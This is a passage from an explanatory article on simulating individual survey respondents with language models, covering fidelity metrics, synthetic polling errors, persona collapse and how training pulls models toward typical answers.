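# Simulating One Person with a Language Model: Why Simulations Drift to the Average and What Individual Reasoning Would Require

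## What it means to simulate one person rather than a population

Social scientists, pollsters and market-research firms use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to stand in for survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt and ask the model to answer a questionnaire as that person. The description, which researchers call a persona, may include only age, sex and party, or several hundred answers the person gave to earlier surveys. The method often estimates averages over many people tolerably well, but predicting what one particular person would answer, and why, is much harder.

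Two neighbours might both rate their support for street surveillance cameras at 7 out of 10. The first wants burglars caught, while the second dislikes cameras but trusts the city with the footage. If the city then announces that it will delete all footage after two days and look at it only after an incident, the first neighbour's support may well fall, since the police will have less to work with, while the second's may rise. A model that has learned how people in general feel about cameras will give both neighbours the same rating. This happens to be right before the announcement, but if their support differs afterwards, the model will be wrong about at least one of them.

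Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, asked more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to respond to concrete situations and to say which values mattered most to them in each. Some people gave similar answers but ranked their values differently. A person's answers to a general values questionnaire only weakly predicted how they ranked their values in a given situation.

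A longer description of a person narrows the group that the model simulates, but the model may still miss how that person differs from the group. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey. They compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the participant's own answers and with the typical answers for someone with the same profile, which they estimated from the human data. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated 0.59 with the typical answers and 0.28 with the participant's own, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 0.55 and 0.26. The real participants' answers correlated only 0.44 with the typical answers for their profiles, so the simulated respondents matched those typical answers more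 closely than the real participants did. Both models are lighter ones from 2025, and the exact figures may not hold for the strongest current models.

### From silicon samples to single people

Argyle, Busby and colleagues started this line of research with *Out of One, Many* (2022). They gave GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, short first-person backstories based on the ideology, party, race, sex, income and age of real participants in US political surveys. For each backstory, the model did a task the participant had done, such as listing four words that describe Democrats. The researchers called the resulting set of answers a silicon sample and made no claim about individuals.

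GPT-3 learned from internet text, and internet users do not mirror the electorate, so its overall distribution of voters is skewed. A researcher can correct for this if the model has roughly the right distribution of votes V for each kind of backstory B, written P(V|B). The researcher takes the share of each backstory, P(B), from a representative survey and sums P(V|B) × P(B) over all backstories to estimate the population's vote. The model does not have to be right about any one participant for this to work. If 70 percent of people with a certain backstory vote Republican, it only has to produce a Republican vote 70 percent of the time for that backstory. Argyle and colleagues said explicitly that their standard, which they named algorithmic fidelity, does not extend to simulating a specific individual.

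Later projects tried to simulate individuals. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) contrast silicon samples based on demographics or invented life stories with "digital twins" of real people. They published a dataset for building such twins, drawn from 2,058 Americans who each spent about two and a half hours answering some 500 questions. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) define a twin's purpose as answering new questions as that person would. They concede that a twin is always a lossy copy, because no set of inputs captures a whole person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024, revised November 2026) asked about people's lives in more depth, using an AI voice interviewer to conduct two-hour interviews with 1,052 US adults.

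A digital twin usually runs on a shared model rather than one made for a single person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made each twin by placing about 128,000 characters of a participant's past answers in the prompt of an ordinary model, GPT-4.1, as a persona. Because only the persona changes from one twin to the next, comparing results from a full persona with those from a demographics-only or empty one shows how much the model gets from the person's own record.

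Digital twins are still mostly used to answer questionnaires. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of individual belief change, sets a more demanding task called average-to-individual reasoning adaptation. Given partial evidence of a person's earlier views, the model has to predict what that person thinks in a new situation, and how their view and reasons change when new evidence arrives.

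### Three levels of fidelity

Any answer to a survey question, or item, splits into two parts. One is the item mean, the average human answer to that item. The other is the person's deviation from it. Somebody who answers 5 where the average is 4 has a deviation of +1. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, use this split to define three levels at which a simulation can be right:

- **Item-mean fidelity:** the average prediction for each item matches the average human answer.
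- **Distributional fidelity:** the predictions also spread around that average as human answers do, with the same shape.
- **Individual fidelity:** each person's predicted deviation also matches that person's own.

The level of fidelity a study needs depends on its purpose. A ministry that wants to know average support for a new tax needs only the item mean. If it wants to know how divided the public is, it needs the distribution. A campaign that wants to know which voters would change sides needs individual fidelity, and so does anyone who lets a digital twin answer on a person's behalf. Of 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 checked only item means, 11 checked distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

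Shuffling a simulation's predictions shows the difference between the second level and the third. If the predictions for one item are randomly reassigned among the participants, their mean and distribution stay the same, but each person now has someone else's prediction. A simulation can therefore get the mean and distribution exactly right and still be useless for predicting individuals.

Ahn and colleagues ran this test on the GPT-4.1 twins that Peng's team had built. They subtracted the item mean from every human answer and every prediction, then squared the correlation between the remainders. This gives the share of the variation in people's deviations that the predictions track. The share was 4.44 percent when each prediction was matched to the right person, and never exceeded 0.036 percent in 10,000 random reassignments of predictions to people. The twins therefore contained some information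 about the people they simulated, but very little.

### What the usual score measures

The score that most twin studies report is simpler:

accuracy = 1 − (average absolute error ÷ range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, the range is 6, so a twin that answers 6 where the human answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. On yes-or-no items, the formula gives the share of matching answers. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026), a paper from the simulation company Semilattice, calls this the field's settled measure of individual-level fidelity, but adds that a model can score well on it while losing most of the variation between people.

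A small example shows how. Five people answer an item 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and three simulations try to predict them.

| Predictions, in the same order | Average error | Accuracy | Correlation across the five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1.2 | 0.80 | undefined: the predictions do not vary |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 1.8 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 2.4 | 0.60 | −1.00 |

The simulation that ignores the person and always answers with the item mean scores best. The simulation that ranks the five people almost perfectly loses ten points because its answers are about two steps too high. The last simulation has exactly the right mean and spread, but it ranks the people in reverse, so only the middle person is placed correctly. Randomly shuffling the five correct answers would score 0.73 on average, which is better than the near-perfect ranking. Many studies check the spread alongside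 the accuracy, but this doesn't solve the problem because shuffled answers also have the right spread.

The score doesn't start from zero in practice either. In Peng and colleagues' studies, answers drawn at random from the scale scored 0.629. The share of exact matches, a stricter measure, also starts well above zero. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, Park and colleagues found that giving everyone the sample's most common answer matched 59.3 percent of responses. Personas based on demographics alone matched 60.4 percent.

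Correlation avoids this problem but misses errors in level. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. A demographic persona might predict 3 for both, and a full persona 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the full persona gets the order right. Correlation measures only the order, so it doesn't show that both of the full persona's ratings are too high. Establishing individual fidelity in the strict sense requires both measures.

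It also matters whether the correlation is computed across questions or across people. Suppose four items have human means of 6, 5, 3 and 2, and a simulation predicts those numbers for everybody. One person answers 7, 4, 4 and 1. Across the four questions, the predictions correlate 0.89 with that person's answers. Another person deviates from the means in the opposite direction on every item, answering 5, 6, 2 and 3, and the same predictions still correlate 0.80 with those answers. Some questions draw higher answers than others from nearly everyone, so a simulation that has learned which ones they are will appear to predict each individual. Ahn and colleagues computed this correlation across questions for 1,567 participants in the data from Peng's studies. The average of other people's answers reached 0.415, and the language model with a full persona reached 0.350.

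The correlation can also be computed across people, one question at a time. The item mean is the same for everyone, so it contributes nothing, and a simulation scores above zero only if it distinguishes between people. The exception is when participants see different versions of a question. This happened in some of Peng and colleagues' experiments, where even empty personas produced a correlation of 0.08 because the model reacted to the version. A fair test holds the wording fixed or adjusts for the difference. With that done, the correlation across people is the right measure for the questions social scientists and firms usually ask, such as which people are more likely to buy a product.

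### The test-retest ceiling

People do not reproduce their own answers perfectly either, so it would be unreasonable to expect a simulation to match a person's answers more closely than the person does. When Park and colleagues put the same survey questions to their participants two weeks later, 79.5 percent of the answers were the same. Toubia and colleagues repeated 88 questions in their fourth wave, with every participant in the same experimental condition as before, and found a self-consistency of 81.72 percent on the accuracy score. Studies often divide a simulation's score by this self-consistency, called the test-retest ceiling. For the Twin-2K-500 twins, this turns a raw accuracy of about 0.72 into a "normalized" 0.88.

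The division corrects only for human inconsistency. Giving the most common answer in Park's sample, which requires no knowledge of any individual, scores 75 percent of the ceiling by the same calculation. The limit on predicting people's deviations is more informative. Ahn and colleagues estimate from the repeated Twin-2K-500 answers that 61.2 percent of the variance in these deviations is stable from one occasion to the next, and the rest is noise that no simulation could be expected to predict. Most of what sets a person apart on a given question is therefore predictable in principle.

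A simulation that predicts a person's usual answer can match their responses more often than their own previous answer does, so self-agreement rates are better read as a benchmark than as a ceiling. If someone picks "agree" on 80 percent of occasions and "neutral" on the other 20 percent, two of their answers will match 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a simulation that always predicts "agree" will match 80 percent of the time.

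### Answers, updates and reasons

Everything so far concerns answers at one moment. The two neighbours with cameras give the same answer, so a simulation that predicts 7 for both is exactly right on every measure above. Telling them apart requires recording more than their answers. Li, Mo and colleagues represent a belief as a stance, from 1 to 10, together with the weights a person gives to various reasons, such as privacy or freedom. A belief update is the change in both after new information. One of their questions to participants is about footage that the authorities keep for only two days. Predicting the update is a separate task from predicting the answer, because the starting stance alone doesn't determine which way a person will move.

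Reproducing a person's way of reasoning requires still more. A simulation might predict correctly that the first neighbour drops from 7 to 4 merely because most people react badly to that announcement. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the missing quality reasoning fidelity. A stance should be traceable through its intermediate steps, change predictably when a premise changes, and draw on pieces of reasoning that also appear on other topics. The paper gives the example of an interviewee who said that people worry less about privacy if they know how others use their data. When that remark is drawn as a graph of causes, making the cameras more transparent lowers the probability of privacy concern from 0.7 to 0.3 and that of opposing surveillance from 0.7 to 0.2. These figures come from the graph, not a second interview, so they illustrate this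 kind of prediction without showing whether it would be right.

Li, Wu and colleagues consider the objection that simulations shouldn't be held to a stricter standard than people, who contradict themselves and often invent their reasons afterwards. They reply that human contradictions still have a history in memory and values, whereas a model's may have none. That seems fair as a statement of the goal, but success is still hard to measure, because the only record of a person's reasons is usually what the person says they are. Li, Mo and colleagues grant that participants may simplify or rationalise when asked. A simulation that matched those reports perfectly would have reproduced the person's account of their reasoning, which may not be how they reached their conclusions.

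## Synthetic opinion polls and the loss of disagreement

Synthetic opinion polls often get the averages and distributions of opinion wrong. Polling still seems like the easiest use of a silicon sample, because it doesn't require simulating each individual accurately.

The Pew Research Center, a US organisation known for its large public opinion surveys, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* in September 2026. In it, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) examined whether digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. They concluded that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly and are especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, adds that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and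 made some answers look nearly universal.

Other researchers had already found both problems. In a Q&A about its polling, the Pew Research Center noted that AI estimates in many studies stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate how much the public disagrees. The earlier studies help explain how one method can make people too similar while exaggerating the differences between groups.

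### Good averages, too little variation

The first results were encouraging. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict the votes of real survey participants in three US presidential elections. According to *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of the research, the simulated and actual votes had tetrachoric correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, a measure that assumes a continuous leaning underlies each two-way choice. The relationships between variables were also similar in the human and simulated samples. Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two categorical answers are associated on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by only 0.026 on average. But the backstories given to GPT-3 included party and ideology, which determine most presidential votes, so the high correlations don't show that GPT-3 could tell apart two people with the same politics.

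*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus, et al., 2023) covered a much wider range of topics. It compared nine models' answers to about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys with those of 60 US demographic groups. The models' opinions differed from the public's about as much as Democrats differed from Republicans on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group narrowed the gap only somewhat. One OpenAI model put more than 99 percent of its probability on approving of President Biden, although the public was divided at the time.

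In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues gave ChatGPT personas based on real participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Each persona rated its feelings towards social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer". The average ratings were close to the human ones, but the synthetic ratings varied less. The relationships between a person's characteristics and their ratings also often differed from those in the human data. Small changes in prompt wording shifted the distribution of answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months.

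Too little variation is a problem even for a researcher who only wants an average. The usual margin of error is proportional to the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of respondents. If the standard deviation is half what it should be, the margin of error is halved too, and a synthetic poll of 1,000 looks as precise as a real poll of 4,000. A researcher can also shrink the reported margin of error towards zero by generating more respondents, but this doesn't make the model represent the public any more accurately.

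Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) connected the lack of variation to social identity in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They studied four models and 16 demographic identities, with 3,200 human participants. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to what outsiders imagined a member would say than to what members said. The answers were also less varied than those of real members, which the researchers call flattening.

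### How a sample can be too uniform and too stereotyped

The variance of a set of answers, the average squared distance from their mean, has two parts when the respondents belong to groups:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

The within-group part measures how much Republicans, for example, disagree with one another. The between-group part measures how far the average Republican is from the average Democrat. A simulation can understate one and overstate the other. Suppose four people in group A and four in group B rate a policy from 0 to 10, and a model simulates all eight.

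| | Group A | Group B | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Simulation | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The overall mean is 6 in both rows, so a simulated poll that reported only the average would be exactly right. The total variance is a quarter lower in the simulation, which makes the simulated public look more united than the real one. Yet the gap between the groups is 4 points in the simulation, twice the real gap of 2. Group membership accounts for a sixth of the variance among the real people and eight ninths in the simulation. Some real members of A like the policy more than some members of B do, but in the simulation every member of B likes it more than every member of A.

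Checking the overall spread would not reliably detect this. If the gap between the simulated groups widened slightly, to about 4.7 points, the total variance would be 6.0, the same as in the human data. The simulation would then have the right overall mean and variance but still misrepresent both groups.

Pew's near-universal answers can arise from the same tendency. Suppose a model always gives a persona the most common answer in that persona's party. If 60 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans favour a policy, every synthetic respondent will favour it, and the difference between the parties will vanish. If 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans favour it, the synthetic parties will split 100 to 0, turning a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap. Real models are less rigid, but the example shows how a pull towards the typical answer can erase group differences on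 one question and exaggerate them on another.

Newer evidence fits this pattern. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The surveys covered seven topics, including health, crime, politics and values, and Ratto grouped respondents by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models understated the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. On some questions about lived experience, such as access to services, the models showed no differences where the surveys had found them. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

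In Ratto's results, the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. Exaggerating the differences between groups can cause this by itself. In the table above, the real group means are 5 and 7 and the simulated ones are 4 and 8, so the simulation is off by one point for each group, as it would be if both groups were given the overall mean of 6. A simulation with the right overall mean therefore beats using that mean for every group only if its gap between the groups is in the right direction and less than twice the real gap. This comparison is hard for the models, though, because the overall average comes from the human survey they are supposed to replace. A model could lose by getting the general level of support wrong even if its group differences were perfect.

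Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) also found that models rely heavily on partisan stereotypes and perform poorly on rarer subgroups. Even reordering a person's characteristics in the prompt changed the answers.

### How large the errors are

Verasight, a US survey company, has measured these errors in a series of published tests. It has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells surveys of real people, but it compares the synthetic answers with its own respondents' answers question by question. The first test, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), used a survey of 1,500 US adults. The average error on the overall results ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. For demographic subgroups, Morris reports an average difference of 8 points. The errors were larger on questions that went beyond what the models could have learned in training.

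The error for a single subgroup can be much larger. In the same test, Futurism reported, GPT-4o-mini overstated Black adults' disapproval of President Trump by 15 points. This is an example from a real poll of the between-group exaggeration shown in the table. The model got the direction of the group's opinion right but made the group look more unanimous than it was.

A stronger model and more information about each person did not reliably make synthetic answers more accurate. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns switched to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and added whether each person voted and one of their attitudes to the profile. The synthetic answers still approximated real poll results only for the most commonly asked questions, and failed on most new questions and on subgroups.

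In December 2025, the company invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, which it put to 2,000 adults. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* compared the adults' answers with synthetic ones and found answer options that more than 5 percent of people had chosen but fewer than 1 percent of synthetic respondents had. This loss is hard to see in an average error. If 6 percent of people hold a view and no synthetic respondent does, the error is only 6 points, even though the view is missing from the synthetic poll.

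### Persona collapse

Two people who share an age and a party will differ in plenty of other ways, so a longer description might restore the missing variety. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,144 invented personas, each defined by 26 characteristics such as country, political ideology, hobbies and physical appearance. The researchers gave the personas to eight models, four general-purpose and four built for role-play. Each persona filled in a 44-question personality test, judged 131 moral scenarios and wrote three introductions of itself. The researchers compared the personality test results with the answers of the Twin-2K-500 participants.

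They treated each set of 44 answers as a point in 44-dimensional space and measured the shape of the cloud of points in three ways. Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one simulated persona nearby, where "nearby" depends on how close that person's nearest human neighbours are. Uniformity measures clumping with the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for points scattered at random and approaches 1 as they gather into tight clusters. Complexity estimates the number of independent directions in which the answers vary around each point.

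All eight models failed at least one of these tests, a result that the researchers call persona collapse. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage, 0.80, but its complexity was only 7.3, compared with 14.4 for people. Seven of the eight models produced populations that were more clumped than the human one. The exception was MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model whose answers were more complex than people's. But its coverage was only 0.06, so despite this variety, hardly any real person had a simulated counterpart.

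Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did little to improve the models' coverage or complexity. One reason may be that the personas combined characteristics at random, and so described unusual people who shouldn't be expected to answer like a real sample. But when Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B profiles of the actual Twin-2K-500 participants, its answers still formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map, while the human answers formed a continuous cloud. Such maps can exaggerate clusters, so this is only supporting evidence.

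The models that followed their instructions best produced the most polarised populations. The researchers assigned each persona a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait. They measured how far apart the low and high personas scored using Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In the example with groups A and B, d is 0.9 for the people and 5.7 for the simulation. Every model whose scores closely tracked the assigned levels had a d above 6, and Qwen3-32B reached 13.7. Xiao and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for differences between human groups.

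That comparison is too harsh because it compares groups defined by the trait with groups defined by something else, such as men and women. Sorting people by their own scores would give a closer human equivalent. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top third and the bottom third differ by a d of about 4.1. The most faithful models still exceed this, Qwen3-32B by a factor of more than three, so the polarisation is real but smaller than the published comparison suggests.

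On the moral scenarios, political ideology explained at most 0.5 percent of the variance in any model's answers, so the personas didn't divide into political camps. Qwen3-4B's personas barely differed at all, and on 17 of the 131 scenarios, all 1,144 gave the same rating. There were no human answers for comparison, but it is hard to believe that such a varied population would be unanimous that often.

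Between 38 and 69 percent of the assigned characteristics that the researchers looked for appeared explicitly in the self-introductions, depending on the model. Differences between personas accounted for 51 percent of the variation in writing style for Qwen3-4B and between 17 and 41 percent for the other models. The rest came from chance differences among each persona's three attempts, so for most models, chance affected style more than the persona did.

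Two groups of related models show the effect of further training a model to play characters. CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B trained further on characters from literature. CoSER-Qwen-32B is Qwen3-32B with similar training, and HER-32B combines such training with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good responses. The last two columns below give the effective number of answer options used, out of five, which is 1 if every persona gives the same answer and 5 if all options are equally common.

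| | Coverage | Clumping | Complexity | Options used, personality | Options used, moral scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 | no data |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 4.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.58 | 3.21 |

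Xiao and colleagues conclude that training aimed at personas makes the collapse worse. The drop in coverage in both groups of models supports this conclusion. The decline was steepest for CoSER-Llama-8B, which used only options 1, 3 and 5 on the personality test and chose 3 for 83.7 percent of its answers. Results on the other measures are more mixed. HER-32B clumped less than the model it started from, and its answers were more complex. On the moral scenarios, all three role-play models used more of the scale than their starting points did. The safest conclusion is that learning to play fictional characters doesn't teach a model to cover the range of real people. The experiment didn't test a different remedy, training on real people's survey answers.

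### The case for synthetic polls, and whether they measure anything

Defenders of synthetic polling can point out that a poll doesn't need to get every individual right, or even every subgroup. Some of their best evidence comes from Verasight's fourth study, for which the company tried to build the strongest synthetic polling method it could. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the synthetic results came close to the real ones on approval of President Trump and on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer questions, the errors reached 12.8 points, and they were larger still when the results were broken down by party.

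Market research is another favourable case. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive compared synthetic consumers with 9,300 human responses from 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products. The method reached about 90 percent of the reliability of the human surveys. A company choosing which of ten toothpastes to develop needs only the average rating of each, so losing the disagreement among shoppers may do little harm. However, the human answers were themselves hypothetical, and the study did not compare the predictions with what people later bought.

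The argument that individual errors don't matter in a poll also depends on the errors being independent. If 1,500 people each misreport their views in their own way, most of the mistakes cancel out in the average. But 1,500 personas usually run on one model, and an error in how that model represents Republicans will skew every Republican persona in the same direction, so adding more personas won't cancel it out.

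Elections allow a direct test of synthetic polls because the estimates can be compared with the actual result. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data for 14 Senate races in November 2026 with averages of conventional polls from the same day. The synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and the polling averages missed it by 6.4. (Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.) Fourteen races is a small sample. Still, an error of 8.3 points is too large to call a close race, even if being about two points less accurate might seem acceptable for a poll that needs no respondents. Forecasters can also often estimate the margin roughly from a state's past votes, without simulating anyone.

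In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) questions whether synthetic polls measure opinion. He distinguishes a measurement, which must be tied to something that exists and can be quantified, from a forecast, which predicts a quantity that hasn't yet been observed. Forecasting an election doesn't require talking to voters, because economic growth, the president's approval rating and incumbency already predict a good deal, and pollsters use such information to adjust their results. Recht accepts that language models are excellent at prediction. He mentions new work by Eva Vivalt in which they forecast the results of randomised trials with surprising accuracy, but even an accurate forecast of what people would say doesn't measure what they think.

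A real poll can show that people have changed their minds since the last one, but a synthetic poll can reflect such a change only if the model can infer it from its training or the prompt. This may be why Verasight's synthetic results were closest to the real ones on familiar questions, where earlier polls gave the model plenty of information. The model's errors on newer questions are more serious for pollsters, who have no earlier polls to consult on those questions.

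Recht is also sceptical of the human data. Pew found that real and synthetic samples differ, but he asks which of them is right and whether we should trust an online survey panel. People do answer carelessly, so some of the variation in their answers is noise. A simulation that perfectly predicted everyone's usual answers would therefore vary less than the raw human data, and some narrowing is acceptable. But noise can't explain why simulated answers to moral questions are unanimous, or why a model pushes demographic groups further apart.

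Recht also wonders whether the fault lies with the models or with the questions people ask them. A model may give the same answer for every computer science professor in their forties who writes a blog, but that description omits whatever makes those professors disagree. If a researcher asks for the single most likely answer, the model can reasonably repeat it for each professor. To fix this, the researcher could ask for a distribution of answers or supply more information about each person. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that more information alone is not enough, because their models were given 26 characteristics but made little use of most of them.

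## Why training pulls a model toward the typical answer

A model that gives every professor the same opinion may have learned little about how professors differ, or it may have learned the full range of their views but produced only the most common one. These faults have different remedies, so it helps to separate their four causes. A persona fits many people, and the model has to average over them. Some of those people wrote very little of the training text. Later training rewards familiar answers. Researchers also often ask for the single most likely answer when they need a range.

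### One persona, many writers

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which simply continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a persona, many different people could have written what comes next, and the best prediction averages over all of them:

P(answer | persona) = Σ P(person | persona) × P(answer | person)

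The sum runs over every possible person. P(person | persona) is the probability that a writer who fits the persona is that person, and P(answer | person) is the probability that that person would give the answer.

Suppose a persona describes a 45-year-old homeowner, and 60 percent of such homeowners worry about burglars and have a 0.9 chance of supporting street cameras, while the other 40 percent distrust the police and have a 0.15 chance. The model should predict support with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60, which fits neither group.

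A model that averages over writers can still reproduce a group's disagreement in a simulated poll. If a researcher draws one random answer for each of 1,000 such personas, about 600 will support the cameras, as in the real group. But the answer drawn for each persona is unrelated to the view of the particular homeowner it represents. A longer persona helps only if the extra details separate people who would answer differently. If the persona mentions a recent burglary, and 90 percent of burgled homeowners are of the worried kind, the prediction rises to 0.825, whereas mentioning a favourite colour should leave it unchanged.

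### People who wrote little of the training text

The weights in this average come from the training text, which is not a representative sample of any population. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models in social simulation, notes that the text heavily over-represents Western and English-speaking people. The text can also over-represent some of the people who fit a single persona. If the homeowners who distrust the police each write a quarter as much as the others, their weight falls from 40 percent to 14 percent, and predicted support for the cameras rises from 60 percent to 79 percent.

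Adjusting the mix of personas to match a census, as Argyle and colleagues proposed, can't correct this error, because the weighting is wrong within each persona. Scarcity of text should therefore cause the largest errors for people who write little, and it should shift the average answer as well as the spread. It won't always reduce variety, because if the people who write little hold the majority view, giving them too little weight can make opinion look more evenly divided than it is.

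### How preference tuning sharpens the distribution

After pretraining, developers train the model to follow instructions and then to produce responses that graders prefer. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the lost variety in the model's responses to the graders. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. A grader with this taste will prefer a conventional response to an unusual one of the same quality, a tendency the researchers call typicality bias.

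They write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log P_base(y | x)

plus a noise term that is the same for every response to the prompt and later cancels. Here r_true is how good the response really is. The base model's probability stands in for familiarity, and α measures how much graders favour it. Preference tuning looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus β times a penalty for moving away from the base model. This problem has an exact solution:

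P_tuned(y | x) ∝ P_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting the reward turns the familiarity term into another power of P_base:

P_tuned(y | x) ∝ P_base(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. The tuned model's probabilities are then the base model's raised to the power γ and rescaled to sum to 1. Any preference for familiar text makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability toward the answers that were already common.

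| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Power 2 (α = β) | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Power 4 (α = 3β) | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

In the middle row, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the probabilities shown, which add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. At power 4, a view that one person in five holds appears in about one simulated answer in 45.

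Sharpening distorts differences between groups in the same way as always giving each party's most common answer, but less drastically. If 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans favour a policy, sharpening with a power of 2 changes these figures to 69 and 31 percent, so the gap almost doubles.

Sharpening can't change the order of the answers. If a tuned model's most common answer is wrong, either the base model's most common answer was already wrong or graders preferred the wrong answer for some other reason. Such preferences enter through r_true, where an advantage equal to β multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7, turning an even split into 73 to 27.

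*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like sharpening in a number-choosing game. Like people's choices, GPT-4's peaked at 33, 50 and 66, but GPT-4 picked the other numbers much less often than people did.

### How strong is the bias?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, they tested whether the more typical response was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42 to 47 percent higher odds of being rated more helpful. In four other datasets, the preferred response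 was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 graded the responses in one of these, so not all of this evidence reflects human preferences.

The bias seems real, but γ can't be calculated from these estimates alone. The regression used the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula needs the log-probability of the whole response. Developers also choose different values of β. Two equally correct responses may also differ in quality, since the more conventional one may be clearer. Equal quality is a more plausible assumption for opinions, because a grader often has no reason to call one answer better.

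Typicality bias also can't explain all of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues found that the diversity of poems written by Tulu 3 fell from 45.4 percent in the base model to 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, and to 10.8 percent after preference tuning. About 70 percent of the loss therefore happened before preference tuning. But supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow the output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can leave a model with too little or too much variety, depending on the model and the data.

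According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), training after pretraining makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much it favors predictable writing when it acts as a judge. The formula concerns only what a model writes, so this finding doesn't contradict it. But the finding suggests that tuned models haven't simply learned the graders' preference for familiar text.

### Asking for one answer

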